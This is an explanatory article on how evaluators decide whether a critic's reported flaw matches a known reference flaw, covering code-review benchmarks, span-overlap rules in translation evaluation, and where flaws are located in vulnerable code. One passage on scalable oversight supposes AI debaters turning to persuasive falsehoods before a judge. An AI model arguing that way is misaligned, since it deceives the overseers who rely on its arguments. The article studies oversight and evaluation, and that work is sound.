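# Criteria for deciding when a reported flaw matches a reference flaw

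## What does it mean for a reported flaw to match a known one?

Referees review scientific papers and programmers review each other's code to find flaws, and large language models (LLMs) now do a growing share of both. To test a reviewer, evaluators often provide a work whose flaws they already know and count how many of those flaws appear in the review.

Counting matches is hard because reviewers do not describe flaws in the evaluator's words. A reviewer may point to a different sentence, describe a mistake's consequences instead of the mistake itself, or write a correction without explaining the problem. Every score therefore depends on someone's judgment about whether the reported flaw is the one on the list.

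The *critic* is the reviewer, whether a person or a model, and the *critique* is the whole review. Each problem the critic names is a *reported flaw*, or *report*. A *reference flaw* is a problem that someone recorded before scoring began. The *matching criterion* is the rule for deciding when a report and a reference flaw are the same. The *matcher* applies this rule and can be a program, a human rater, or an *LLM judge*, which is a language model with the rule in its prompt. A reference flaw is a *hit* when at least one report matches it.

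### Counting hits and misses

Once the matcher has finished, three counts follow, which Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SWR-Bench*, a benchmark for AI code review, define in the usual way. A true positive (TP) is a reference flaw that at least one report hits. A false positive (FP) is a report that hits no reference flaw. A false negative (FN) is a reference flaw that no report hits. From these come the standard measures:

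precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

As long as no two reports match the same flaw, precision is the share of reports that match a flaw on the list of known flaws. Recall is the share of flaws on the list that the critic found. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it is closer to the lower of the two.

Suppose a program has four reference flaws and a critique contains five reports, two of which each match a different flaw. That gives two true positives, three false positives and two false negatives, so precision is 2/5 (40%), recall is 2/4 (50%) and F1 is about 44%. If the evaluator relaxes the criterion slightly and accepts a borderline third report as a match for a third flaw, precision rises to 60%, recall to 75% and F1 to about 67%, even though the critique is the same. Precision and recall both rise because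 accepting the report removes one false positive and one false negative.

The criterion can be a sentence in a rater's instructions or a numerical threshold. In *CodeFuse-CR-Bench* (2025), another code-review benchmark, a program compares each report with every reference flaw and averages two similarity scores, one for location and one for meaning. It counts a match if the highest average exceeds a threshold. The choice of threshold therefore partly determines the recall of every critic in the benchmark.

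### Where reference flaws come from

Many evaluators plant the flaws themselves. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested a range of AI reviewers on them. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. The errors in a first attempt had been too easy, so Litvak made some of the later ones by deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how a study calculated its main outcome. All seven errors that no system caught were deletions. Deletions are also awkward to match, because they leave no faulty passage for a critic to mark.

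An evaluator who plants a flaw can record everything about it while making it. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, used 150 planted errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Each record holds the error's location, the original and altered text, the type of error, its severity, a description and the correct answer, so a matcher can compare a reported flaw with the planted one on almost any point. The record may still be wrong. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, checked by hand 40 of the errors that their pipeline had inserted into papers and judged 33 to be valid, 5 ambiguous and 2 not errors. A critic who correctly doesn't report one of those two is still given a false negative.

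Other evaluators collect flaws that earlier reviewers found. Zeng and colleagues took theirs from the discussions around pull requests, which are proposed code changes that other developers read before a project adopts them. An LLM extracted the changes that reviewers had asked for, and two human annotators checked each case. The benchmark defines a complete request as one that gives the location, the underlying problem and a solution, but the stored record holds only the type of change, a description and the identifier of the related code revision. Before the annotators talked through their differences, their agreement had a kappa of 0.66, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. So even people who could read the whole discussion did not always agree on what the reviewer had objected to. Fewer than a third of the reference flaws concern how the program behaves. The rest concern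 structure and upkeep, so many of the flaws are not bugs.

A third source of reference flaws is the later fix. In *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave a language model the first version of a code change and the version that developers finally merged, and had it explain why a reviewer might have wanted the difference. On 100 pull requests, the model recovered an average of 81% of the 126 comments that human reviewers had made, without seeing any of them. Luo and colleagues then applied the procedure to 339 programs written by AI coding agents, using a held-out reference solution in place of the merged version, and obtained 882 reference flaws. The weakness of this method is that a fix shows what changed, but the model has to guess why. In the second use, nobody had repaired the agent's code, so some differences may just be another acceptable way to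 write the program.

Whatever the source, the list of known flaws is rarely complete, which harms precision more than recall. The best system in Litvak's test made 512 comments. Counting every comment that matched no planted error as false would put its precision at about 14%, but the ten papers surely had other faults that nobody had assessed. Litvak therefore gives no precision figure, and Luo and colleagues also report only recall for their reviewers. Song computes precision but warns that when a critic finds a real defect that wasn't planted, it counts as a false positive.

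Clean works partly solve this problem. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) injected 357 errors into copies of 30 recent preprints, sorted by type and by three levels of severity, and also had each critic review an untouched copy of every paper. Because the untouched copies could contain flaws of their own, they used LLM panels and automatic checks of the mathematics and numbers to sort the complaints into confirmed issues, false positives and ambiguous cases. Zeng and colleagues are stricter. They could find no flaw in half of their 1,000 pull requests, and they count any comment on those as false. This takes less work, but it penalizes a critic for reporting a real flaw that the screening missed.

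### Why a right-or-wrong verdict is not enough

Evaluators could avoid matching flaws by asking the critic only whether the work is sound. Much research on scalable oversight, the study of how people or weaker models can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot easily check, has done this. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) object that a judge can reject a bad argument for a bad reason, which gives little reason to expect the judge to be right on a harder problem. They give the example of debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. If the judge's accuracy falls as the questions get harder, the questions may be too difficult for the judge, or the debaters may have turned to persuasive falsehoods. Evaluators can distinguish these cases with a record of where each argument goes wrong, but not with verdicts alone.

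*FindTheFlaws* supplies such records in five datasets, and an extended version of the paper (Recchia et al., 2025) describes how they were built. The datasets have different fields, which limits the matching criteria an evaluator can use with each.

| Dataset | Work under review | What the record holds |
|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | Worked solutions in mathematics, science and finance, with an error that an LLM inserted | The error, its step, the resulting answer and the effect on the solution |
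| GPQA Diamond Plus | Deceptive solutions to hard science questions, most of them revised by experts | The number of the step with the first error |
| Adversarial MedQA | An LLM's own answers to medical exam questions | Clinicians' written accounts of what is wrong |
| CELS | LLM arguments on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban | A label for each sentence and the experts' explanations |
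| Python650 | Arguments that a program does or does not work | Programmers' comments on the faults in each argument |

A correct verdict doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. In four of the 95 TheoremQA problems, the corrupted solution still reached the correct answer. In Python650, annotators found faults in 323 of the 648 arguments that reached the right conclusion about the program.

Recchia and colleagues test critics on two tasks. In the first, the critic only has to tell correct work from flawed work. They call this task "match", but it is not matching in the sense used here. In the second, "error-grading", an LLM judge decides whether the error the critic names is equivalent to the one the expert recorded. On one set of Python650 arguments, the best model scored an F1 of 0.970 on the verdicts but named the recorded error in only 76.8% of the flawed cases. On a harder set, where every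 argument has the right verdict and the wrong reasons, the best model named the recorded error in 40.1% of cases.

The critics may not be responsible for all of that drop. Human experts scored 59.6% and 26.4% on the same two error-grading tasks, and Recchia and colleagues suspect that people describe errors inconsistently. The judge also compared each answer with a single annotator's explanation, so a critic got no credit for finding a real fault that this annotator had not mentioned.

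### One bug and five reports

A small example shows how much the choice of criterion matters. The faulty line comes from an illustration in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), a study of OpenAI's code critic CriticGPT. The second function was added for this example.

```
1  def make_rows(n):
2      return [[]] * n
3
4  def add_entry(n, i, entry):
5      rows = make_rows(n)
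6      rows[i].append(entry)
7      return rows
```

The programmer wants `n` empty rows and then puts an entry into one of them. But multiplying a list in Python repeats references to the same item instead of copying it, as D'Aprano (2021) explains in *Shallow copy occurs when list multiplication is used to create nested lists*. All `n` rows are therefore the same list, so line 6 changes every row. *2.2.6 Sequence Types* in the Python documentation has a nearly identical example, with the remark that it "often haunts new Python programmers".

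The reference flaw has four fields. The location is line 2. The type is a shared mutable object, meaning one changeable object that several parts of a program use as if each had its own. The cause is that every row refers to the same list, so changing one row changes them all. The fix is to build each row separately, with `return [[] for _ in range(n)]`.

Now take five reports:

- **A** marks line 2: "Each entry here points to one and the same list, so writing to one row writes to them all."
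- **B** marks line 2: "This multiplication raises an error when `n` is negative."
- **C** marks line 6: "This append changes every row, because the rows are all the same list."
- **D** offers `return [[] for _ in range(n)]` as a replacement for line 2, without explanation.
- **E** marks no line: "This function may have a problem with lists."

Report B is false as well as irrelevant. Python treats a negative `n` as zero, according to the documentation, and returns an empty list without raising an error.

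We can turn these into a score by supposing that five files each contain a copy of the code and that one critique covers all five, with report A on the first file, B on the second and so on. This gives five reference flaws and five reports.

| Matching criterion | Reports that count | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Same line | A, B, D | 60% |
| Same cause | A, C | 40% |
| Same line and same cause | A | 20% |
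| One code change would resolve both | A, C, D | 60% |
| Same file and same general subject | A, B, C, D, E | 100% |

Recall for the same critique ranges from 20% to 100% depending on the criterion, and precision changes with it because each report here matches either its own flaw or none. The criteria in the two 60% rows accept different reports, though an evaluator who saw only the scores would think they agreed. The same-line rule accepts B, which gives a false cause, and rejects C, whose explanation is right. The single-code-change rule, which Luo and colleagues use, does the reverse.

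Combining several fields into one score does not solve the problem either. Song's matcher gives 3 points for the exact line, or 1 for a line within five of it. Shared keywords earn up to 4 more points and the right type earns 1, and a report needs 2 points to match. Report B matches on its line number alone. Report C is four lines away, so it gets 1 point, and without a type label it matches only if the critic happened to use at least a quarter of the keywords in the record. Song acknowledges that a report can earn credit for its location alone without identifying the error, and did not check the matches by hand.

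An evaluator could also give B or C partial credit. But the reports differ in more than degree. A programmer who acts on D repairs the function without learning what was wrong with it, while one who acts on B adds a check for negative numbers and leaves the bug in place.

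## How closely must the marked text overlap?

Line numbers are easy to compare because they either match or don't. But reviewers of prose usually mark a *span*, a continuous stretch of text, and two people who object to the same thing often start or end their spans in different places. Researchers in information extraction, where programs mark the names and events in a document, faced this problem long before AI reviewers existed.

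### Names, events and their borders

The Message Understanding Conferences (MUC) were contests in information extraction that the US defense research agency DARPA funded from the late 1980s. At the fifth, programs read articles and filled in forms, for example about the companies in a joint venture. A scoring program then compared each entry with an answer key that people had written. Chinchor and Sundheim (1993), in *MUC-5 Evaluation Metrics*, sort the results into these categories:

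- *Correct*: the entry and the key are equivalent.
- *Partial*: they nearly match.
- *Incorrect*: both have an entry, but the two don't match.
- *Missing*: the key has an entry and the program has none.
- *Spurious*: the program has an entry and the key has none.

Recall and precision follow from the counts:

recall = (correct + ½ partial) / (correct + partial + incorrect + missing)

precision = (correct + ½ partial) / (correct + partial + incorrect + spurious)

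The half point was a convention, and the organizers of the seventh conference dropped it, according to *MUC-7 Test Scores*.

The categories distinguish failures that a plain count of hits would merge. In an example from Chinchor and Sundheim, two invented systems each get 10 of 45 possible entries right and 10 partly right, and both have a recall of 33%. But the first system fills in the remaining 25 entries wrongly, while the second gets 5 wrong and leaves 20 blank. For a reviewer, a wrong entry corresponds to misjudging a faulty passage, and a blank corresponds to never noticing it.

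An entry can be partly right in more than one way, and the MUC categories do not record which. Segura-Bedmar, Martínez and Herrero-Zazo (2013), in *SemEval-2013 Task 9*, a contest on finding drug names in medical texts, therefore scored borders and labels separately. Programs had to mark each name and label it as a generic drug, a brand, a group of drugs or a substance not approved for human use. The organizers scored every program in four modes:

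- *Strict*: the borders and the type must both be the same.
- *Exact*: the borders must be the same, whatever the type.
- *Partial*: the spans must overlap, whatever the type.
- *Type*: the type must be the same and the spans must overlap.

The documentation of nervaluate, a Python program that computes these scores, gives a small example. In the table below, 1 means a correct answer and ½ means a partial one.

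| Name in the key | Program's answer | Strict | Exact | Partial | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phenytoin (drug) | phenytoin (drug) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| warfarin (drug) | of warfarin (drug) | 0 | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| propranolol (drug) | propranolol (brand) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| contraceptives (group) | oral contraceptives (drug) | 0 | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| tikosyn (brand) | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| none | healthy (brand) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
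| **F1** | | **20%** | **40%** | **60%** | **40%** |

The key has five names and the program gave five answers, so precision, recall and F1 are equal in every mode. The documentation's totals are somewhat higher, which fits a seventh, fully correct name missing from its table. The exact and type modes both give 40%, but exact mode accepts "propranolol" with the wrong label, while type mode accepts "of warfarin" with the wrong boundaries.

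In the contest, six teams entered 16 runs. The University of Turku's third run came first in type mode, with an F1 of 77.7%, but seventh in strict mode, with 64.8%, and ninth in exact mode. So the Turku program was good at noticing and labeling drug names, but less good at finding where they began and ended. Segura-Bedmar and colleagues ranked the runs by strict score, although they thought strict mode might be too restrictive for their purpose. A program that looks for dangerous drug combinations can still use a name with an extra word attached.

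An evaluator who doesn't require identical borders must decide how much difference to allow. Under the loosest rule, one shared word is enough. Ding, Yankoski and Weninger (2024) give an example in *Span-Oriented Information Extraction*. A program that should mark "Tim Cook" as a person in "Apple CEO Tim Cook sold his Texas house" is counted as correct if it marks "Cook sold his Texas" as a person. They cite such cases as the reason strict matching is still the standard in the field.

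Some evaluators have tried rules in between. The BioNLP'09 Shared Task, a contest on extracting biological events from papers, accepted a marked span if it lay entirely within the reference span plus one word on either side. This rule stops a program from marking half the sentence, but still lets it mark a single word of a long phrase. The organizers reserved the right to adjust the definition to prevent abuse.

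Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, use a stricter threshold. They divide the length of the overlap by the length of the shorter span and require at least 0.8. Two spans of similar length must nearly coincide to match. But if one span lies inside the other, the ratio is always 1, so a mark that covers a whole paragraph still matches a one-word error in it.

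### Three rules for marked errors

Translation research has studied these choices for flaws more closely than any other field. Professional raters mark the errors in a translation, often under a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which they also record each error's type and severity. Researchers then test whether an AI critic marks the same errors. *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza, 2026) compared the rules researchers use to decide whether two marked errors match. Under all three rules below, each report can match at most one reference flaw, and each reference flaw at most one report.

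Under *exact match* (EM), a report matches a reference flaw only if the two spans start and end at the same characters. Under *match with partial overlap* (MP), they match if they share at least τ characters, where the evaluator chooses τ, often 1. Both rules give full credit for a match and none otherwise, so precision is matches divided by reports, and recall is matches divided by reference flaws.

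*Match with partial overlap and partial credit* (MPP) also requires only one shared character, but the credit depends on how well the spans fit. For each matched pair, the matcher works out what share of the report lies inside the reference flaw, and what share of the reference flaw lies inside the report:

precision of a pair = shared characters / characters in the report

recall of a pair = shared characters / characters in the reference flaw

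It then divides the total precision of all the pairs by the number of reports, and their total recall by the number of reference flaws. A report without a match adds nothing to the total precision but still counts toward the number of reports.

Suppose a medical paper contains the sentence "Patients took 50 g of aspirin, which proves that it is safe for all." It has two reference flaws: "50 g" (4 characters, counting the space), which should be in milligrams, and "proves that it is safe for all" (30 characters), which claims too much. A critic makes three reports. The first marks "took 50 g of aspirin" (20 characters), the second marks exactly the 30 characters of the overclaim, and the third marks "Patients" (8 characters), where nothing is wrong.

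| Rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1/3 = 33% | 1/2 = 50% | 40% |
| Partial overlap, τ = 1 | 2/3 = 67% | 2/2 = 100% | 80% |
| MPP | (4/20 + 30/30 + 0) / 3 = 40% | (4/4 + 30/30) / 2 = 100% | 57% |
| Character totals | 34/58 = 59% | 34/34 = 100% | 74% |

The last row shows a fourth method, common in practice. The matcher counts characters across the whole text instead of scoring each pair. Here, 34 characters are in both a report and a reference flaw, 58 are in some report, and 34 are in some reference flaw. The 2025 contest for automatic translation evaluation at WMT, the main conference on machine translation, used a version of this method, with half credit when a critic found an error but gave the wrong severity. *Automatic Labelling of Speech Translation Errors* (2026) follows the same protocol, and Thellmann and colleagues report a character score alongside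 their 0.8 rule.

Character totals favor critics that find long errors. If the critic in the example had found only the overclaim, its recall would be 30/34, or 88%, and if it had found only the dose, 4/34, or 12%. Under MPP it would be 50% in both cases. The dose is off by a factor of a thousand and could kill someone, yet it counts for less than a seventh as much as the overclaim because it is shorter. In MQM, each span stands for one error and is weighted by the severity the rater chose, not by its length. Perrella and colleagues conclude that character totals are unsuitable for judging critics against such data.

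Character totals also don't depend on the number of reports, so a critic that marked every faulty character separately would get a perfect score. Perrella and colleagues acknowledge that this may be acceptable when an evaluator cares mainly about where the errors are. For example, if a program only highlights doubtful passages for a human editor, it matters little whether a highlight represents one error or two.

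### Longer marks and fewer marks

Perrella and colleagues tested matching rules by deliberately making critics worse and checking which rules then gave them lower scores. Nobody knows the true ranking of critics, so they couldn't judge a rule by whether it reproduced that ranking. They had four language models mark errors in the MQM data that WMT released from 2022 to 2024, and then altered the models' output.

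In one test, they lengthened every marked span by adding characters at both ends. The longer spans locate flaws less precisely and identify no new ones, so the critic's score should fall. It fell steadily under MPP and dropped to almost nothing under exact match after a few added characters, but it rose under partial overlap with τ = 1. In the aspirin example, adding just seven characters to the end of the false alarm on "Patients" would extend it to the "5" of the dose, and a critic that had missed the dose would get credit for finding it.

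*Thakaa at AlexandriaX-2026* (2026), which describes an entry in a contest on dialectal Arabic, reports that widening the entry's error spans raised its score by 0.9 points out of 100. The contest's scorer averaged a character-overlap F1 with a score for error classes. When the team scored the same change with MPP, the gain was only 0.2 points, because the added characters covered more of the reference errors but made each mark less precise.

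In the other test, Perrella and colleagues randomly deleted some of each critic's reports. The critic then finds fewer errors, so its score should again fall. Whether the score fell depended on how they combined the results from many translations, and hardly at all on the overlap rule.

*Micro-averaging* pools the reports and reference flaws from all the translations and calculates precision, recall and F1 once. *Macro-averaging* calculates a score for each translation and takes the mean. (In information extraction, these terms often refer to averaging over types of name instead of texts, as Ding and colleagues use them.) As the deletions increased, the scores fell under micro-averaging but rose under macro-averaging.

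The reason is that between 19% and 77% of the translations in the test sets had no errors. By the usual convention, a critic gets an F1 of 100% on a translation with no reference flaws if it reports nothing, and 0% if it reports anything. If three of four translations are clean and the fourth has two errors, a critic that finds both errors but raises one false alarm in each clean translation has a macro F1 of 25%, while a critic that never reports anything has 75%. Micro-averaging gives the first critic 57% (precision 2/5, recall 2/2) and the second 0%.

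Perrella and colleagues deliberately exploited this by deleting a critic's output wherever it had reported only one error, which raised the macro scores further. Chinchor and Sundheim faced a similar problem in 1993. They excluded from their scores any field that was blank in both the key and the program's form, because immature programs leave many blanks. Counting these fields as correct would have changed the rank of all 17 systems in one test from the previous conference.

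The same problem can arise in any test of reviewers that mixes flawed and clean work. Half of the pull requests in SWR-Bench are clean, so macro-averaging with this convention would give a critic that never commented an F1 of 50%.

### How the rankings move

Perrella and colleagues also ranked 13 critics on the MQM data from the 2025 contest, which covers translation from English into Korean and from Japanese into Chinese. Nine were entries in the contest and four were the language models that they ran themselves. These are the ranks of four of the thirteen:

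| Critic | Exact match (micro) | Partial overlap (micro) | MPP (micro) | WMT25 character totals (micro) | MPP (macro) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235b | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| AIP.sec | 1 | 7 | 6 | 12 | 3 |
| XCOMET-XL | 12 | 6 | 8 | 3 | 13 |
| AutoLQA41.sec | 13 | 13 | 13 | 11 | 1 |

AIP.sec can rank first or second to last of the thirteen, depending only on the overlap rule. It makes few reports, but they are fairly accurate. Under MPP, its precision is 37%, the highest of the thirteen, and its recall is 12%. AutoLQA41.sec is an extreme case of the problem with macro-averaging. Its recall of under 6% puts it last under micro-averaged MPP but first under macro-averaging with all four overlap measures. Qwen3 235b has the highest recall, 31%, and falls from first to tenth when the averaging changes from micro to macro.

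Some of these changes in rank reflect only small differences in score. Under micro-averaged MPP, the critics in fifth to ninth place are all within 0.9 points of one another, so AIP.sec's ranking sixth rather than seventh means little. The moves from one end of the table to the other are harder to dismiss.

Rankings of critics can also stay much the same when the overlap rule changes. Thellmann and colleagues had professional translators mark errors in 225 test questions machine-translated into nine languages, then compared five automatic critics' marks with theirs. GPT-5.2 came first under both their 0.8 rule (F1 of 55%) and character totals (48%), and GPT-4o-mini and LLaMA-4 came last under both. Only the middle two, XCOMET-XXL and Mistral-Large, changed places. XCOMET-XXL, which tends to make more and shorter marks, led by 28% to 23% under the 0.8 rule and trailed by 26% to 28% on characters.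 Most reasonable rules will rank a critic first if it is much better than the rest.

Based on their tests, Perrella and colleagues recommend MPP with micro-averaging. They also used this rule to score human raters. In four test sets, three separate groups of raters had marked the same translations, so the researchers treated one group's marks as the reference and scored the other two groups as critics. The human F1 ranged from about 28% to 44%. On the same data, the best language model scored within 0.1 points of the better human group in one test set and 2 to 12.5 points below it in the others.

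These figures give a baseline for reading other scores of this kind. A critic of translations with an F1 of 40% does about as well as a trained professional scored against other trained professionals, so that score isn't necessarily a failure. The figures don't show why raters disagree, because MPP lowers the score both when two raters mark different errors and when they mark the same error with different boundaries.

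### The same error with different borders

Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, know of the case for MPP but choose not to use it as their main measure. They accept the advice to micro-average but keep partial overlap with τ = 1. They care more about whether a critic found the same error as the expert than about exactly where each marked its borders. If an expert marks one wrong word and a critic marks the phrase around it, MPP removes much of the critic's credit, even though both may have the same mistake in mind.

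To see how much this matters, Popov and colleagues scored the same reports in three ways: by partial overlap, by MPP and by meaning. To match by meaning, they gave GPT-5.4 both lists of errors and told it to match those that described the same error, even if the borders differed. Three professional linguists had independently marked errors in 600 translations from English into Russian. Popov and colleagues used two of the linguists as references and scored the third, along with their own AI critics, against each. The table shows F1 scores. The MPP values for the third linguist and for GPT-5.4 as critic are calculated from the paper's reported changes in precision and recall.

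| Critic | Partial overlap, τ = 1 | MPP | Matching by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.7% | 34.8% | between 51.7% and 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.9% | 39.6% | 51.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.3% | 36.8% | 54.1% |
| Third expert | 45.5% | 40.2% | 53.1% |

With simple overlap, all three models beat the human expert. With MPP, the order reverses, with the expert first and GPT-5.4 last. Almost all the change comes from precision, which falls by 14 to 20 points for the models and by about 6 for the expert. The models' recall hardly changes, as one would expect if they find the right places but mark too much text around them.

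Both sides can claim that this result supports them. It fits the prediction of Perrella and colleagues' lengthening test, since the models mark wider spans than people do and simple overlap doesn't penalize this. For Popov and colleagues, it shows that MPP can make a difference in marking habits look like a difference in skill. Matching by meaning partly supports Popov and colleagues, since it puts the expert level with the models and not clearly ahead. But it doesn't support the ranking under simple overlap either, which put the expert last. Popov and colleagues' strongest system, which merges the reports of all three models, stays ahead of the expert under both simple overlap (52.1%) and matching by meaning (56.4%).

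The evidence from the language model is weaker than it looks because GPT-5.4 was both the matcher and one of the critics. It may have accepted matches more readily for reports written the way it would write them. Popov and colleagues call the method exploratory and did not have people check its matches. They also concede that the comparison between humans and models depends on the definition of a match.

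One shared character doesn't prove that two people have found the same error. A critic may mark a phrase for its tone while the expert marks a word in it for its meaning, and simple overlap will count this as a hit. Overlap rules can also miss real matches. Matching by meaning gave the expert a higher F1 than even the loosest overlap rule, presumably because GPT-5.4 also matched some errors whose marks don't touch. For example, when a verb doesn't agree with its subject, one reader may mark the verb and another the subject.

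Differences over where an error begins and ends explain only part of the disagreement between people. Going from MPP to matching by meaning raises the third expert's score only from about 40% to 53%. Much of the remaining disagreement must be about which passages are wrong at all, and that depends partly on how long people look. The experts spent a median of 14 minutes on each translation, compared with roughly 68 seconds for the raters who marked English–Russian translations for WMT in 2025. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2025), which introduced the marking scheme that these experts used, raters who followed the scheme marked 90% of the errors that WMT's raters had marked, while WMT's raters had marked only 21% of the errors marked under the scheme. A critic as thorough as those experts would get low precision against WMT's list under any of the overlap rules, because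 most of the errors it reported would not be on the list.

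## Which place counts as the location of a flaw?

Every overlap rule compares the critic's mark with one the evaluator has already placed. But a flaw can have several locations, and they may be far apart.

Report C from the first section marks line 6 and explains the bug correctly. The programmer made the mistake on line 2, by using the same list for every row of the table. The mistake takes effect on line 6, where the append changes every row, and becomes visible on line 7, when the function returns the wrong table. The obvious repair is on line 2, but a programmer could also change line 6 to `rows[i] = rows[i] + [entry]`, which builds a new list for one row and leaves the others unchanged. `add_entry` would then work, and an evaluator who copied the reference location from this fix would record line 6. Report C would then have the right location and report A the wrong one, although the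 bug and the reports are the same.

### The exploited statement and the changed line

Most datasets of vulnerable code take the location of a flaw from its fix. Ouchebara and Dupont (2026), in *Beyond the Diff*, describe the usual method, which is to find the commit that repaired a vulnerability and label the lines it deleted or modified as vulnerable. Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues (2026), in *SBVUL*, object that a fix often adds a check before the dangerous statement and leaves the statement itself unchanged. They wanted a list of *exploitable statements*, the ones that perform the operation an attacker can exploit. A typical example is a call to `memcpy`, C's function for copying memory, with an unchecked size.

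They drew 200 pairs at random from the PrimeVul Paired test set, with at most ten from any one project. Each pair is a vulnerable C or C++ function and its patched version. Claude Opus 5.5 received the numbered source code, the public description of the vulnerability, the commit message and the patch, and proposed the exploitable statements with a rationale. Two of the researchers separately checked the first 20 functions and met to settle their doubts, then did the same for the other 180. They revised the list of statements for six functions, mainly where the model had marked a guard (a check) instead of the statement that performs the exploited operation.

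The small number of corrections could mean that the model was accurate, or that people tend to accept a plausible suggestion. It doesn't measure how often two experts would have chosen the same statements without the model's suggestions. Opus 5.5 was also one of the critics that the researchers later tested, and they acknowledge that the list may be biased toward its judgments of what is exploitable.

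The finished list has 380 exploitable statements, and the patches changed only 37% of them. In 113 of the 200 functions, the patch changed no exploitable statement. Fifty-eight patches only inserted code. A critic that marked exactly these 380 statements would have a precision of 37% when scored against the changed lines, and no hits in those 113 functions. A critic that had only learned where programmers tend to put checks could score higher without knowing what an attacker would do. This is why Pinzger and colleagues say that scoring against changed lines rewards identifying the fix.

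Changed lines can also be the wrong location for a flaw for trivial reasons. In 946 of the 15,932 vulnerable C/C++ functions that Ouchebara and Dupont collected, the fix only inserted code, but the usual labeling method still marked some old lines as vulnerable. Often the programmer had just wrapped those lines in a new `if` block, which changed their indentation.

There is still a case for using the patch as the location. Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark*, distinguish the *trigger site*, where the unsafe operation happens, from the *patch site*, and choose the patch site because defenders need to know what to investigate and repair. A program can also extract patch sites from public records without anyone judging what is exploitable. Their benchmark asks only for files, so the choice matters when the repair is in a different file from the harm,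 but not when a patch inserts a check a few lines above a `memcpy`. The median task has three reference files and 14.8% of tasks have ten or more, so a critic that names only the file where the attack succeeds will miss most of the reference files.

### When the flaw is something missing

In the following C fragment, `find_name` returns a null pointer (one that points to nothing) if the record has no name. The copy on line 3 then crashes the program.

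```
1  char *p = find_name(record);
2  int len = record->len;
3  memcpy(out, p, len);
```

Suppose the programmer inserts `if (p == NULL) return;` after line 1. No existing line has changed, and arguably no existing line was wrong. Researchers have several conventions for giving such a flaw a location, and they disagree even on three lines of code:

| Convention | Reference location |
|---|---|
| Lines that the fix deleted or modified | None |
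| The statement right after the inserted code | Line 2 |
| Any statement before which the check would work | Lines 2 and 3 |
| The statement that the check protects | Line 3 |

The second and third conventions come from *Evaluating & improving fault localization techniques* (Pearson, Campos and colleagues, 2016), a study of programs that rank the statements of faulty Java code by how suspicious they are. It reports that about 30% of real fixes only add code. Earlier studies had not said how they handled these cases. Pearson and colleagues reasoned that a tool should point to where the programmer needs to add the code, just before the next statement. Often the code could go in more than one place. In one example, a missing condition could have gone before, between or after two similar conditions. They therefore worked out by hand every place where the new code would have fixed each bug, and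 accepted any of them.

Ouchebara and Dupont use the fourth convention. Their program looks for an existing statement that shares a variable with the inserted code and, where possible, fits a known pattern, such as a check and the use it protects. It finds a location for 99.3% of the functions that the usual recipe leaves with none, but some of those locations may be wrong. The best evidence is one of the stricter patterns for 54.5% of these functions but only a shared name for 27.7%, and a manual audit of the rules is still to come. Leaving these functions out would also distort a benchmark, since insert-only fixes account for 42% of the memory leaks and 40% of the null-pointer bugs in the collection.

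Even this method doesn't work for some omissions. Pinzger and colleagues had to replace four of their pairs because the vulnerable function contained no exploitable statement. Each of these functions was missing a statement, and the omission did harm only in other functions. Replacing the pairs was reasonable for a test of whether critics can find exploitable statements, but it means the test doesn't cover flaws of this kind. Papers have such flaws too. A referee reading a paper with one of Litvak's deletions might mark the methods section, the first result that depends on the missing text, or nothing.

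An arbitrary location can be easy to guess. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studies AI agents that handle airline and retail customers and sometimes stop before they finish the job. When an agent takes a harmful action, a program can replay the run to find the decisive step, which is the first database change after which the correct actions no longer lead to the right result. When the agent just gives up, there is no such step, so the label goes by convention where it gave up. Replay confirmed a decisive step in only 66 of the 596 failures checked this way.

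On three sets made up mostly of such omissions, a rule that always named the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time, beating every method that read the runs. On failures with a confirmed step, the rule did little better than chance. Some of the other methods' errors came from not being told that the give-up point counts as decisive. When Naagarajan and Streif told Mistral-Small-24B this, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set and from 5% to 31% on another. An evaluator who tests location should at least tell the critic which location to name.

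### The first wrong step

Evaluators of step-by-step mathematics and science usually score only the first wrong step, which avoids the choice between cause and consequence. *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, a benchmark by Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), applies this rule to 237 numbered solutions that three AI models wrote for hard physics questions. The reference location is the earliest step that contains a false statement about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the solution's earlier reasoning.

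Their instructions to annotators include an example problem in which a body falls from height R. Step 2 of the solution uses 2R instead, and the later steps use 2R consistently. Step 7 separately uses a wrong displacement. The reference location is step 2, even though the error in step 7 determines the final answer.

The rule spares annotators two difficult judgments. The first is which error caused the wrong answer, which Yeadon and colleagues consider a less reliable judgment than finding the first false claim. The second is whether a step that reasons correctly from a false premise is itself wrong. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark for logical and scientific reasoning, gives this question as its reason for scoring only the earliest error.

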